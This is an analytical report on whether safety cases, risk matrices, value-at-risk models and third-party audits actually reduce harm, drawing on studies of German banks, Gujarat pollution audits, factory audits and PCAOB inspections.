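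Accident reports are a biased source for judging audits. If an auditor finds a corroded pipe and the company replaces it, there is no accident to report. Investigators also know which hazard caused the accident, while the auditor had to pick it out from hundreds. But the same complaint recurs in different industries. Allford, in *The process safety audit*, asks whether such audits have become a "corporate comfort blanket", and notes that investigators criticised auditing after the 2005 explosion at BP's Texas City refinery and the fire at the Buncefield oil depot in England later that year. An independent panel reported in January 2007 that BP's refinery audits had focused on compliance, so BP had a clear warning about the limits of its paperwork about three years before the Gulf spill.

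### Do safety cases lower accident rates?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, argued in a 2011 paper that nobody had shown that safety cases reduce risk. Most of the literature consisted of opinions about them or advice on writing them, and she found no careful comparison with other kinds of regulation. She also objected to the method, because engineers who set out to argue that a system is safe will tend to notice evidence that it is. She wanted them to look instead for ways it could cause harm.

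The best-known example in favour of safety cases is the British offshore oil industry. In 1988 an explosion and fire on the Piper Alpha platform killed 167 people. After a public inquiry, the government required a safety case for every offshore installation, and no British platform has had a disaster on that scale since.

Thirty years without another such disaster is weaker evidence for safety cases than it seems. Suppose that before the change the industry could expect one every 20 years, and that safety cases halved the rate. The chance of 30 years without a disaster would then be about 47%, only about twice the 22% chance if safety cases had done nothing. The government also made other changes around the same time, including a new offshore safety regulator and compulsory emergency valves on pipelines, and any of these could have helped. Counting gas leaks, which are much more common than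 disasters, would provide more data but wouldn't separate the effects of the different changes.

Defenders of safety cases respond to the lack of evidence by pointing out, fairly, that most of the alternatives haven't faced such a test either. They respond to concerns about bias by saying that a good safety case includes the evidence against it, and that an independent reviewer should try to find flaws in the argument. Some recent methods require authors to write down possible objections and answer each one. Rae and Alexander, who are more sceptical, agree that trying to demonstrate safety can help. An engineer who attempts a formal proof that a design meets its safety requirements may discover that the requirements are ambiguous or that the design has a bug.

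But the Nimrod had an independent adviser, so appointing a reviewer is not enough. Defenders of safety cases can say that the Nimrod's was a bad one. *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, by Risktec, a consultancy that works in this field, concludes that safety cases are worthless unless safety is part of the engineering and operations. That is probably true, but a regulator still has to tell good safety cases from bad ones, and the people who signed off the Nimrod's either couldn't or didn't try.

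Haddon-Cave wanted to reform safety cases, not abolish them. He proposed renaming them "Risk Cases", so that authors would start by looking for risks instead of assuming safety, and making them short, easy to understand and "home-grown". With a home-grown case, the people who operate a system would at least have worked through its dangers themselves. BP could not claim this for its spill plan, which it had bought from a subcontractor.

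## How risk scores and models can mislead while looking precise

Few directors have time to read a full safety case. With one risk score per hazard, a director can look down a list of fifty and see which to fix first, provided the scores put the hazards in the right order.

### How a risk matrix works

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side and severity along the other. Someone judges both for each hazard, finds the cell where they meet and reads off a colour or a number. In the oil industry, according to JPT, a petroleum engineering magazine, green means the risk is acceptable, yellow means the company should monitor it and reduce it if possible, and red means the company must act. Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, notes that matrices are used in areas ranging from terrorism to highway construction, and that little research had rigorously checked whether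 they improve decisions.

The table shows a small example matrix in which probability and loss each run from 0 to 1 and are divided into three equal bins. A loss of 1 is the worst the organisation considers. Each cell gives the range of expected losses (probability times loss) that hazards in that cell can have.

| | Low loss | Medium loss | High loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| High probability | Green, 0 to 0.33 | Yellow, 0.22 to 0.67 | Red, 0.44 to 1 |
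| Medium probability | Green, 0 to 0.22 | Yellow, 0.11 to 0.44 | Yellow, 0.22 to 0.67 |
| Low probability | Green, 0 to 0.11 | Green, 0 to 0.22 | Green, 0 to 0.33 |

Suppose risk A has a probability of 0.34 and a loss of 0.34. Both are just inside the matrix's medium bin, so A is yellow, with an expected loss of 0.116. Risk B has a low probability of 0.32 and a medium loss of 0.66, so it is green, but its expected loss is 0.211. A ranks higher on the matrix even though B's expected loss is almost twice as large. A company that followed the matrix and could afford to fix only one of them would fix A.

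Cox looked for ways of colouring a matrix that would at least prevent the worst mistakes. His minimum condition, weak consistency, is that every red risk should have a higher expected loss than every green one. The lowest-probability row always includes risks with a probability close to zero, and so is their expected loss, however bad the event would be. A red cell in that row would therefore contain risks smaller than some of the green ones. So a weakly consistent matrix can't have red cells in its lowest-probability row or, by the same reasoning, in its lowest-severity column.

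The Geismar team called a burst reboiler severe but "improbable", so a matrix that met Cox's condition could not have shown it in red. An organisation might reasonably colour such a risk red anyway, because one loss that destroys the company can be worse than a thousand small losses with the same total. The colour would then no longer stand for expected loss, and the people reading the matrix would need to know that.

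Risk matrices perform worst when the more likely hazards cause smaller losses. Suppose a two-by-two matrix divides both scales at 0.5, and every hazard's probability and loss add up to 0.75. A hazard with probability 0.65 and loss 0.10 is high on one scale, so the matrix ranks it above a hazard with probability 0.40 and loss 0.35, which is low on both. But the first has an expected loss of 0.065 and the second 0.14. The matrix makes the same mistake with every pair of these hazards that it puts in different ranks, so ranking those pairs at random would be more accurate. The blog Eight to Late (2009) points out that many organisations face such a mix of frequent small problems and rare large ones.

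Putting numbers in the cells of a risk matrix can make it more misleading. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) describes matrices as so common that everyone uses them without question. On an ordinal scale, 4 is worse than 2 but not necessarily twice as bad, yet many organisations rate likelihood and severity from 1 to 5 and multiply the two. Suppose each step on both scales means ten times as much. A hazard rated 3 for likelihood and 3 for severity then has the same expected loss as one rated 1 for likelihood and 5 for severity, because it is a hundred times more likely and a hundred times less severe. Multiplying the ratings gives the first hazard a score of 9 and the second a score of 5.

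### Value at risk

Banks have far more data than a plant that has never exploded, so they can replace the colours with statistics. For their trading they have mostly used value at risk, which is the loss that a portfolio should exceed only rarely. If L is the loss over a period and α is the confidence level, then

VaR = the smallest amount ℓ for which P(L > ℓ) ≤ 1 − α.

Losses should exceed a one-day value at risk with a 99% confidence level on about one trading day in a hundred. If daily gains and losses follow a bell curve centred on zero, the 99% value at risk is 2.33 times their standard deviation. A bank whose daily gains and losses have a standard deviation of $10 million would report a value at risk of $23.3 million.

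The 99% value at risk doesn't measure how large losses are on the worst 1% of days. A trader might earn $1 million on most days but have a 0.5% chance each day of losing $500 million, for an average loss of about $1.5 million a day. The 99% value at risk would still show no loss, because the $500 million loss is expected on fewer than one day in a hundred.

Value at risk also depends on how the bank uses past data to estimate future losses. Banks typically use one to three years of data, so the figure is low after a calm period, even if a crisis is about to begin. *The Strategic Under-Reporting of Bank Risk* (Begley, Purnanandam and Zheng, 2017) records that the Swiss bank UBS lost more than its reported value at risk on up to 25 days in one quarter. With about 63 trading days in a quarter, it should have expected fewer than one such day.

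### Why a bank gains from a low estimate

Regulators require banks to fund part of their business with shareholders' money, or capital, which absorbs losses before depositors suffer any. Under the first Basel agreement, of 1988, a bank generally needed the same capital for every corporate loan of a given size, however risky the borrower. Banks could therefore earn more by choosing riskier borrowers within the same category. Basel 2 tried to correct this by letting large banks estimate each borrower's probability of default, the chance that the borrower fails to repay within the next year. A bank needs less capital for a loan when this estimate is lower.

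A bank that estimates its own borrowers' chance of default benefits if the estimate is low. The outcome of a single loan is little evidence that the estimate is wrong, because a borrower with a 0.4% chance of default and one with a 0.3% chance will both probably repay. The bank can also underestimate the risk without anyone lying. Suppose five defensible models put a borrower's chance of default at 0.30%, 0.35%, 0.40%, 0.45% and 0.50%, and the truth is 0.40%. A bank that always finds good reasons to prefer the lowest will underestimate the risk by a quarter. Any firm that measures its own risk against a limit, including an AI developer with risk thresholds, faces the same temptation.

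Supervisors had some defences against this. They had to approve each model, and banks had to check the models every year against actual defaults. But many banks had more than a hundred models with thousands of parameters.

### German banks' loans

Behn, Haselmann and Vig (2021), in *The Limits of Model-Based Regulation*, tested whether these incentives affected the estimates. They used the German central bank's register of loans of at least €1.5 million for 2008 to 2012. Of 1,603 banks, 45 had chosen to use their own models. These banks moved their loans to the new system one portfolio at a time, as supervisors approved the models. They also reported default estimates for loans still under the old system, where these had no effect on capital.

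This let Behn and his co-authors compare estimates that two banks made in the same year of the chance that the same company would default. One bank's required capital depended on its estimate, while the other's didn't yet. The estimates should have been about the same, but they were 22% to 29% lower where they counted towards capital. For a typical borrower, that reduced the required capital by 12.5% to 17.5%.

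The estimates were also too low. Loans under the new system had an average estimated default rate of 1.8%, but between 2.1% and 3.0% of them defaulted each year. If the banks had used actual default rates, they would have needed another €34.7 billion of capital for these loans, or 76% more. The banks also charged higher interest on these loans than on loans under the old system (8.8% against 7.9% on average), which suggests that their lending staff knew about the risk.

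An honest failure to foresee the financial crisis doesn't explain the difference between the two groups, because the same banks' estimates for loans under the old system were about right in 2008 and slightly too high afterwards. The underestimates also continued through the German recovery and were larger at banks with less capital to spare.

It is less clear how the banks did this. Estimates for existing loans didn't fall when the loans moved to the new system, so staff apparently weren't just lowering the old figures. The problem was worse for new lending. By 2009, estimates understated actual defaults by about 0.8 percentage points more for loans made in the year after the reform than for loans made in the year before. Loan officers may have stopped recording bad news that didn't appear in a borrower's accounts.

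The models that supervisors approved first ranked borrowers by risk of default more accurately than the others did. But their risk estimates were too low overall, and capital requirements depend on the level of those estimates. Behn and colleagues don't weigh this harm against the reform's benefits, such as the extra lending by large banks.

### Different banks, same loan

Plosser and Santos (2018), in *Banks' Incentives and Inconsistent Risk Models*, made a similar comparison using American syndicated loans, which several banks make jointly to one borrower. Since the banks share the same loan, differences in their estimates can't come from differences between loans. Banks with less capital reported lower risk, especially for large, risky and opaque loans. Plosser and Santos still found this pattern after allowing for each bank's usual level of optimism. In an earlier version of the study,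 they found that banks' estimates of default risk could differ by as much as one percentage point across a whole portfolio. Weaker banks' estimates were also less closely related to the price of the loan, so they seem to have contained less information.

But banks can disagree about a borrower without trying to save capital. *Are Banks' Internal Risk Parameters Consistent?* (Firestone and Rezende, 2013) compared nine large American banks and also found wide differences in their risk estimates for the same loans, but only a few banks' estimates were consistently high or low. *Banking on Disagreement* (Jin, Kleymenova and colleagues) links such disagreement to banks' models and private information as well as their incentives. So the differences alone don't show that banks are gaming the rules, and the connection with low capital is better evidence that they are.

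### Trading losses larger than the bank predicted

Researchers can find out much sooner whether a bank's estimate of its trading risk was too low. Begley and his co-authors collected 497 quarterly reports from 16 large American, Canadian and European banks between 2002 and 2013, and counted "exceptions", the days on which a bank's trading loss exceeded its 99% value at risk. A bank that takes bigger risks should report a higher value at risk, so if it measures honestly it should still have an exception on only one day in a hundred.

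The banks were too cautious in calm years and far too optimistic during the crisis. They had 0.09 exceptions per quarter in 2002 to 2006, 1.52 in 2007 to 2009 and 0.15 after that. The average over the whole period is misleading because, at 0.54, it is close to the expected 0.63.

Bad luck could explain that pattern, so Begley and colleagues compared each bank with its own average and with other banks in the same quarter. When a bank's capital was one standard deviation lower (a typical amount of variation), it had 1.17 more exceptions the next quarter.

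The banks that lost capital may also have happened to have the worst models for a crisis, so the researchers used a feature of the Basel rules to deal with this. A bank's capital for trading was normally three times its average ten-day value at risk. A bank with five exceptions in a year moved from the "green" zone to the "yellow" zone, where it faced closer scrutiny and a multiplier that rose towards four. A bank about to enter the yellow zone had a strong reason to be careful, while one already there had less left to lose. Banks on the green side averaged 0.28 exceptions in the next quarter, compared with 2.38 on the yellow side.

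This test is less convincing than the first. It includes only 24 quarterly observations from the yellow side, and a bank with many recent exceptions may have a worse model. The gap was almost as large among only the banks near the boundary, but banks with two recent exceptions may still differ from banks with seven. Sizova also found under-reporting in a larger data set.

The under-reported amounts were modest relative to a bank's total capital. Begley and his co-authors estimate that a bank with capital one standard deviation lower would under-report its value at risk by about 20%. The trading requirement averaged 4.1% of the banks' main capital in 2008, so a fifth of it would be less than 1% of that capital. More worryingly, the link between low capital and exceptions was strongest when the whole financial system was under stress, which is when supervisors most need accurate figures.

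### What the Basel rules now do

After the crisis, the Basel committee proposed restrictions on internal models so severe that GlobalCapital titled an article on the plan *Basel isn’t trying to fix bank models, it wants them gone*. Banks objected that standard formulas would make capital less sensitive to risk. A representative of the Association for Financial Markets in Europe, quoted in Credit Benchmark (2017), said that banks should keep their models wherever they had enough data.

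The final Basel III agreement of 2017 still lets banks use models for many loans, but it sets minimum values for some estimates. It also has an "output floor", which stops a bank's models from reducing its total risk-weighted assets (the figure that determines its capital) below 72.5% of what the standard formulas would give. The floor may be too low to catch the problem in Germany. In the German data, the average risk weight was 49% for loans under the new system and 61.6% for loans under the old one. The first is about 80% of the second, so a bank with those averages would have been above the floor. The comparison is rough because the two groups contained different loans.

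For trading, the agreement replaced value at risk with expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 2.5% of cases. The trader with a 0.5% chance of losing $500 million would have a one-day expected shortfall of about $99 million. Unlike value at risk, expected shortfall takes into account the size of extreme losses, but the bank still has to estimate how likely those losses are.

The United States still hasn't finished adopting these rules. In March 2026 its bank regulators replaced a 2023 proposal with new ones (R Street Institute, *Basel Capital Proposals Are Getting a Much-Needed Update*, 2026). In May, Bautzer and Wilkes reported that the new version had no deadline, which would make it hard for risk teams to get the money to prepare (*One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, 2026). By 1 December the Federal Reserve was preparing to finalise its rules, according to EconoTimes'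 *Federal Reserve Nears Basel III Proposal and GSIB Surcharge Framework*.

### Numbers as answers and as prompts

Banks have also used risk models in their own management, and some have trusted the results much more than others. Mikes (2011), in *From Counting Risk to Making Risk Count*, studied two large banks closely between 2001 and 2005, then interviewed risk staff at five more between 2006 and 2010. All seven calculated some version of economic capital, which extends value at risk to the whole bank. It is an estimate of the largest likely loss from all the bank's risks, usually over a year.

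At four banks the risk managers were what Mikes calls quantitative enthusiasts. "Fraser Bank" (a pseudonym) gradually extended its models from market prices to loans, then to tax and computer failures, and based managers' pay partly on the results. But the numbers were less objective than they looked. When a new method would have charged the fastest-growing division for more capital, the division fought it for two years, until the head of the economic capital team and his staff left. His successor came from that division. The method the bank finally agreed on raised the charge for every division but didn't radically change any one division's.

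Enthusiasts also tended to limit their job to what they could measure. At one investment bank that lost heavily in the crisis, the director of risk methods told Mikes that reducing the bank's exposure had not been his decision, or even his to suggest, "because it's not my job".

Risk managers at the other three banks were sceptical of the figures and treated them as signs of a trend and a reason to ask questions. At "Goethebank", divisional risk committees spent 15 to 30 minutes of their meetings on the quantitative reports and 45 to 90 minutes on special topics that nobody could measure. A risk officer at another of these banks turned down a loan to an American sugar company with excellent accounts because the business depended on a government subsidy. The subsidy later ended and the company failed.

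That story may be selective, because people tend to remember the loans they were right to refuse. Scepticism could also be costly. In 2002 Goethebank's economic capital figures showed the insurance division's shareholdings getting riskier, but managers acted only after the losses had reached the accounts. Mikes doesn't compare the losses of the two groups of banks, so the interviews can't show which approach was safer. Larger samples are needed to test whether powerful risk officers make banks safer.

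### When a crude score is better than none

The usual defence of risk matrices is close to the way the sceptics use numbers. Talbot (2018), a practitioner who accepts many of Cox's criticisms, says that a matrix keeps a workshop on track, makes priorities more consistent and starts a discussion that is sometimes more useful than the rating. Talbot also argues that critics have studied the matrix without looking at how people use it.

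A simple calculation supports part of this defence. Suppose that probability and loss are unrelated, and that each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. For two hazards picked at random, the three-by-three matrix at the start of this section gives the right order 56% of the time, the same colour 43% of the time, and the wrong order, as it did with risks A and B, only about 1% of the time. If the company tosses a coin whenever the colours match, it will put about 77% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% if it guessed every time.

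The advantage disappears if the more likely hazards are much milder, as in the two-by-two example. It also depends on people putting hazards in the right bins, though this is easier than agreeing whether a probability is 0.32 or 0.34.

There is much less evidence from real organisations. Talbot relies mainly on experience, and Cox found little research either way. In the German study, though, banks' estimates were more accurate when no capital depended on them. People may therefore rate risks more honestly with a rough score that a team uses only to decide what to discuss than with a precise one that determines somebody's budget or bonus. A company can also easily check whether people apply its score the same way, by asking two groups to rate the same hazards separately and comparing the colours they assign.

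## How the choice and payment of auditors affects what they report

A second group's rating of a hazard is a useful check only if that group has nothing to gain by agreeing with the first. Many organisations get this check from a third-party auditor whom they choose, pay and can replace. Regulators, investors and customers see the auditor's report but can't see how careful the work was. So an auditor may lose the client by reporting problems and face no penalty for overlooking them.

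Letting companies choose their own auditors can make audit reports unreliable across a market, even if most auditors are honest. Suppose ten audit firms each audit ten factories, five of which break a pollution limit. Nine firms report what they measure, and the tenth passes everyone. If every factory that fails moves to the tenth firm the next year, that firm will have 55 clients, including all 50 polluters. The honest firms will have lost half their clients without anyone paying a bribe, and all 100 factories will have clean reports.

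### The Gujarat experiment

The Indian state of Gujarat used this arrangement for pollution audits. In 1996 its High Court ordered the factories most likely to pollute to submit a yearly audit, because government inspections did not seem to be working. An auditor visited each plant three times a year, measured pollutants in its wastewater and chimney gases, and reported to the plant and to the state regulator.

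The court had foreseen the conflict of interest. An audit firm could work for the same plant for at most three years in a row, and an auditor who filed false reports could lose the right to practise. But hardly anyone checked the auditors' work. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees for an audit, although a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a typical textile plant, so many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements. The regulator distrusted the reports and reviewed them only briefly. Industry then asked the court to abolish the audits because the regulator wasn't following them up.

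*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a test of a different system, which the researchers ran with the regulator in 2009 and 2010. The sample was all 473 plants that needed an audit in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers picked 233 plants by lottery for the new system and left the other 240 under the old one.

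Under the new system the researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and auditors were paid a fixed 45,000 rupees from a common pool, whatever they reported. Staff from engineering colleges back-checked a random 20% of the auditors' readings by repeating them without warning, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year pay depended on accuracy. The more accurate half earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

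Near the end, the colleges also back-checked some plants under the old system, without warning the auditors that they might. For particulates (soot and dust), the auditors had reported 7% of these plants as over the limit, but the back-checks found that 59% were. So out of every 100 plants, auditors passed 93, and at least 52 of those were over the limit. A regulator who knew nothing about a plant could have assumed a 59% chance that it was over the limit. A clean audit report would have lowered that to 56% at best, so the regulator would have learned almost nothing from it.

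The auditors also tended to report readings just below the limit, perhaps because these show compliance without looking implausibly low. The table shows the share of particulate readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

| | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Auditors' readings | 73% | 39% |
| Back-checks | 19% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system falsely reported 29% of readings as within the limit. The new system cut this by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. The table shows that some auditors still made up particulate readings.

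Some audit firms worked under both systems at the same time, and they reported more violations at the plants in the new one. The difference therefore can't be due to better auditors choosing the new system. The firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, and did so when they had a reason to.

### Did the plants pollute less?

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of plants. It was 0.21 standard deviations lower on average under the new system. For one of the measures, the amount of oxygen the wastewater removes from a river, a fall of that size would be about 43 milligrams per litre. The legal limit was 30, and the average was 191 at plants whose water received no further treatment.

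The estimate is imprecise, and the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from almost nothing to about 0.4. A few very dirty plants under the old system also raised the estimate a lot, and capping the most extreme readings reduces it to between 0.11 and 0.14. Duflo and colleagues argue that the extreme readings were genuine, because those plants had records of violations and their other samples were also bad. Most of the improvement was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from zero.

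The dirtiest plants cut their pollution but mostly stayed over the limit, so the share of readings within the limit hardly rose. This makes sense given how the regulator punished plants. It threatened to close the plant or ordered its power cut off in over 70% of cases when its own inspectors found a reading more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% when the reading was less than 1.5 times the limit. Honest audits would probably have achieved little if the regulator had never punished anyone.

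### Which part of the reform mattered?

The researchers had too few plants to test each change separately, so they tested them as one package. Their figures still suggest that higher pay alone would have given auditors no reason to measure anything. Taking the measurements cost an auditor an estimated 26,000 rupees more than making them up, while the new fee was only 21,000 rupees above the old average, and auditors could have kept the extra money and gone on inventing readings.

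Accuracy pay probably helped. When it began, at the start of the second year, the pollution that auditors reported under the new system rose by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one. The researchers didn't assign accuracy pay by lottery, so something else that changed at the same time could have caused the rise. The bonus was also too small to fully explain why auditors reported honestly. The gap between the top and bottom rates was 17,500 rupees, so an auditor with average costs would still have made 8,500 more by cheating. Some auditors presumably feared losing their place in the scheme or their licence, which would make the back-checks essential.

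The experiment covered only two years, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually collude with auditors. They later reported in a summary that the Gujarat government adopted the reforms in January 2015. Its adoption of the reforms shows that they were politically possible, but doesn't show whether auditors have stayed honest since.

Back-checks also worked well in Gujarat because another team could measure the same chimney a few days later. A back-check would also have caught the missing seal at Geismar. But a second team can't measure whether a vessel has a one in a thousand chance of bursting this year, so it could only repeat the analysis and see whether the results agreed.

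### Who finds violations in factories

Clothing and electronics brands often require their suppliers to follow a code of conduct on safety, hours and pay, and rely on private auditors to check. According to a summary, *Monitoring Global Supply Chains* (Short, Toffel and Hugill, 2016) analysed nearly 17,000 audits of nearly 6,000 suppliers around the world and found that auditors recorded fewer violations when the supplier paid for the audit than when the buyer did. They also recorded fewer when someone on the audit team had been to the factory before, when the team had less experience or training, and when all its members were men.

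*Monitoring the Monitors* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2014), an earlier account of the research, reports that auditors with more audit training found significantly more violations, but those with higher degrees did not. It also argues that the results support rotating auditors and not letting suppliers pay them.

The sample is much larger than Gujarat's, but a count of recorded violations is weaker evidence than a back-check. A factory that an auditor has visited before may have fixed the problems from last time. Suppliers that pay for their own audits may also be better run or sell to less demanding brands. Still, the result on payment is consistent with the Gujarat experiment, and differences in factory safety seem unlikely to explain why all-male audit teams recorded fewer violations.

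The best-known failure of a factory audit happened at Ali Enterprises, a clothing factory in Karachi, Pakistan. On 11 September 2012 a fire there killed more than 250 workers, many of whom could not get out because exits were locked and windows were barred. Weeks earlier, the factory had received a certificate under SA8000, an international standard for working conditions that includes fire safety. RINA, an Italian certification company, had issued it after a local subcontractor audited the factory.

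Factories normally pay for SA8000 certification themselves, so there was a conflict of interest here. But we can't tell from one case whether it caused the failure. The subcontractor may have been careless or incompetent, or managers may have unlocked the doors for the visit. In 2020 a Pakistani court convicted two men of starting the fire deliberately, which no auditor could have predicted. But workers need to be able to get out however a fire starts, and an auditor can see bars on a window.

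Having the buyer pay for the audit doesn't entirely remove the conflict of interest. A brand that depends on a cheap supplier may not want to hear that the supplier's building is dangerous, and may care more about having a certificate to show its customers. In Gujarat, plants lost control over both choosing and paying their auditors, and neither task passed to anyone who profited from a clean report.

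### Inspecting the auditors of company accounts

In the United States, companies still hire and pay the auditors who check their accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act left this arrangement in place but created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), a public body that inspects the auditors. In a statement on its 2026 budget, the PCAOB said it had over 500 inspectors, who examine 220 to 230 audit firms a year. They review the files of selected audits to see whether the auditor had enough evidence for the opinion. This is less direct than a back-check in Gujarat, because the inspectors don't recount the stock in the client's warehouse.

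Some foreign governments have refused to let the PCAOB inspect auditors in their countries, even when those auditors' clients sell shares in the United States. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared these auditors with ones the PCAOB could inspect. Auditors open to inspection were more willing to warn that a client might go out of business, and their clients showed fewer signs of manipulating their profits. Countries that keep inspectors out may differ in other ways, so this evidence is weaker than if access had been assigned at random.

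Lawsuits may put similar pressure on auditors. *Do PCAOB Inspections Change the Effect of Litigation Risk on Audit Quality?* covers 34,559 yearly records of audit clients from 2005 to 2019, and measures pressure from the regulator by how many deficiencies inspectors had found. Audits were better where that pressure was higher and where there had been lawsuits, but lawsuits made less difference where the pressure was already high. These are correlations, but they suggest that inspections and lawsuits can partly substitute for each other.

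The PCAOB found far fewer problems in its most recent reports on the largest audit firms than it had before. The table uses figures from *Big Four firms show significant improvement in PCAOB audit inspection results* (Ho and Flook, 2026) to show the share of inspected audits in which the auditor lacked enough evidence for its opinion. Such a deficiency doesn't mean the accounts were wrong.

| Audit firm | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
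|---|---|---|---|
| Deloitte | 21% | 14% | 5% |
| Ernst & Young | 37% | 28% | 5% |
| KPMG | 26% | 20% | 13% |
| PwC | 18% | 16% | 9% |
| BDO | 86% | 60% | 34% |
| Grant Thornton | 54% | 48% | 33% |

The combined rate for the first four firms, known as the Big Four, fell from 20% to 8% in one year. Ernst & Young credits a $1 billion investment in technology and staff. George Kramer, who worked in the PCAOB's legal office for 12 years, suspects that the PCAOB has become a more lenient inspector (*Are the Big Four Auditors' PCAOB Inspection Results Too Good to Be True?*, CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2026).

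Kramer's evidence is circumstantial. In 2025 the House of Representatives passed a bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, but the Senate removed that part. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the PCAOB, has since replaced all but one of the PCAOB's board members. Audit firms can ask the board to change a draft report, and one law firm told them there had "never been a better time" to challenge findings. The board finished all four reports on the Big Four on the same day in 2025, but in 2026 the dates were spread over nine weeks, possibly because some firms objected. Kramer calculates that a fall this large would happen by chance 1 time in 14,000, but admits his explanation is speculative.

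Ruling out chance doesn't show that the inspectors became more lenient. They choose most audits because these look risky, so a change in how they choose could also have lowered the rate. The 8% rate is also less surprising beside the Big Four's 12% in 2020, reported by Thomson Reuters, than beside the figures for 2022 to 2024. The inspectors still found faults in 66% of the brokerage audits they inspected in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Majority of Brokerage Audits Flagged for Faults, Watchdog Says* (2026). But Kramer's suspicion is specifically about the largest and most influential firms, so faults found elsewhere aren't evidence against it.

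A back-check would help here too. A separate team could re-inspect a sample of audit files from 2024 and 2025 without knowing what the first inspectors concluded. The law keeps most of the inspection process confidential, so outsiders can't do this themselves. Kramer suggests that the auditors' clients ask what changed between the draft and final reports and why, and that Congress investigate.

The PCAOB now has less money and is punishing auditors less. The SEC cut its 2026 budget by 9.4% to $362 million (CFO Dive). In November the board approved a 2027 budget of $350 million, which the SEC still has to clear (Umesh, 2026, *PCAOB approves five-year strategy and $350m budget for 2027*). The financial penalties the PCAOB imposed fell by half in 2025, to about $17.6 million (Bloomberg Law, 2026, *US Audit Enforcement Plunges Under Interim Watchdog Leader*). It has also proposed dropping a requirement,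 adopted in 2024, that the largest audit firms have an outside expert evaluate their quality controls (Law360, *PCAOB Eyes Rollbacks Of Biden-Era Quality Control Rules*). If the deficiency rate falls again next year, it will be even harder to tell whether auditors improved or inspectors looked less closely.

### When client-paid auditors can be trusted

Supporters of client-paid auditing argue that auditors have a reputation to protect. Suppose an audit firm has 100 clients of equal size, and one threatens to leave unless the firm approves false accounts. Giving in saves 1% of the firm's business. If a scandal would cost the firm all its business, giving in makes financial sense only if the chance of discovery is below 1%. For a firm with five clients, the threshold is 20%, so a small firm has much more reason to give in. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation works better in markets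 with a few large audit firms, and mention some evidence that auditors known for accuracy charged more even in Gujarat.

However, Andersen had a famous name and many clients, and it still approved Enron's accounts. The calculation treats an audit firm as one person, but a partner whose bonus depends on a single large client may risk the whole firm's reputation. Credit rating is another market with a few large firms. Duflo and colleagues cite a 2011 comparison of two agencies' ratings of the same companies, where one agency was paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the agency paid by companies seemed to have more business at stake.

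Reputation also works only if people find out that a report was wrong and can hold the auditor responsible. This happens fairly often with company accounts, because a company that hides its losses may run out of money, and its investors can then sue. It is much rarer with fire safety, because most factories with locked exits never burn down. Mistakes by the outside evaluators whom AI developers hire to look for rare, severe dangers may also seldom be discovered.

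A better argument for letting auditors keep the same clients is that some audits require knowledge that takes time to build. Any certified team could measure a chimney's emissions in Gujarat, but a new auditor may need a year or more to understand a large bank's books. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer periods in such cases. However, auditors in the factory study recorded fewer violations at places they had visited before, which is an argument against long assignments. One compromise is a fixed term of several years that the client can neither shorten nor extend. Gujarat's old three-year limit was weaker because it let a plant drop a strict auditor after one year.

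Client-paid audits can also be cheaper, as they were in Gujarat, partly because auditors there skipped the work. Duflo and colleagues estimate that the reform cost about $1,300 per plant and reduced pollution by an amount worth about $7,300. They call these figures far from definitive, and their costs include equipment to reduce pollution but not the expense of running it. Still, the costs would have to be several times higher to cancel the benefit. The people exposed to the pollution also had no say in which auditor the plant hired.

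## How effects on harm are measured, and what inspection and accreditation achieve

The Gujarat researchers could tell how honest audits affected pollution because they returned to the factories months later and measured it. Organisations and regulators more often count completed procedures, such as hazards reviewed, staff trained or sites visited. These counts cost little and can be accurate, but like the forklift drivers' attendance sheet, they don't show whether anyone is safer.

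The Department of Labor Office of Inspector General (2016) describes this problem at OSHA. The office's earlier audits had found that OSHA could not show that reducing fines encouraged employers to improve safety, and lacked evidence that the states' own safety programmes worked. OSHA could presumably count the fines it had reduced, but that count would not show whether the reductions had that effect.

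### Why harm is hard to measure

Researchers can also compare accidents at organisations that use a practice with accidents at those that don't, but this comparison has four problems. Safer firms tend to be the first to adopt a practice voluntarily, better systems record more incidents, firms change several practices at once, and disasters are rare.

Injury rates can make a voluntary safety programme look effective even if it does nothing. Members of OSHA's Voluntary Protection Programs, which recognise employers with good safety systems, have far fewer injuries than the average for their industry. But as the economist David Levine told Congress in *Randomized Government Safety Inspections Reduce Worker Injuries with No Detectable Job Loss* (2012), a firm needs a below-average injury rate to join and to stay in. Suppose 100 average firms adopt the programme's methods, and the methods have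 no effect. Two years later, some of the firms will have fewer injuries by luck, and only those can join. The data will then show that injuries fell at member firms after they adopted the methods.

Selection can also make a good practice look bad. *Hospitals accreditation status in Indonesia* reports slightly higher death rates in accredited hospitals, possibly because these hospitals take more of the severely ill patients.

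Better record-keeping can hide an improvement in safety. A plant might have 100 injuries a year and record half of them. If a new safety system cuts the injuries to 80 but gets staff to record 90% of them, recorded injuries rise from 50 to 72. Something similar happened in the late 1980s, when OSHA fined a few large factories millions of dollars for poor records. According to Levine, the injury rates that very large factories reported then more than doubled. Recorded injuries can also fall without any improvement in safety, if managers who fear another inspection stop writing injuries down.

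Changes also tend to happen at the same time, as they did in the British offshore industry after Piper Alpha, so it is hard to tell which one helped. And after a bad accident, injuries would probably fall somewhat even without any changes, because a more ordinary year tends to follow an unusually bad one.

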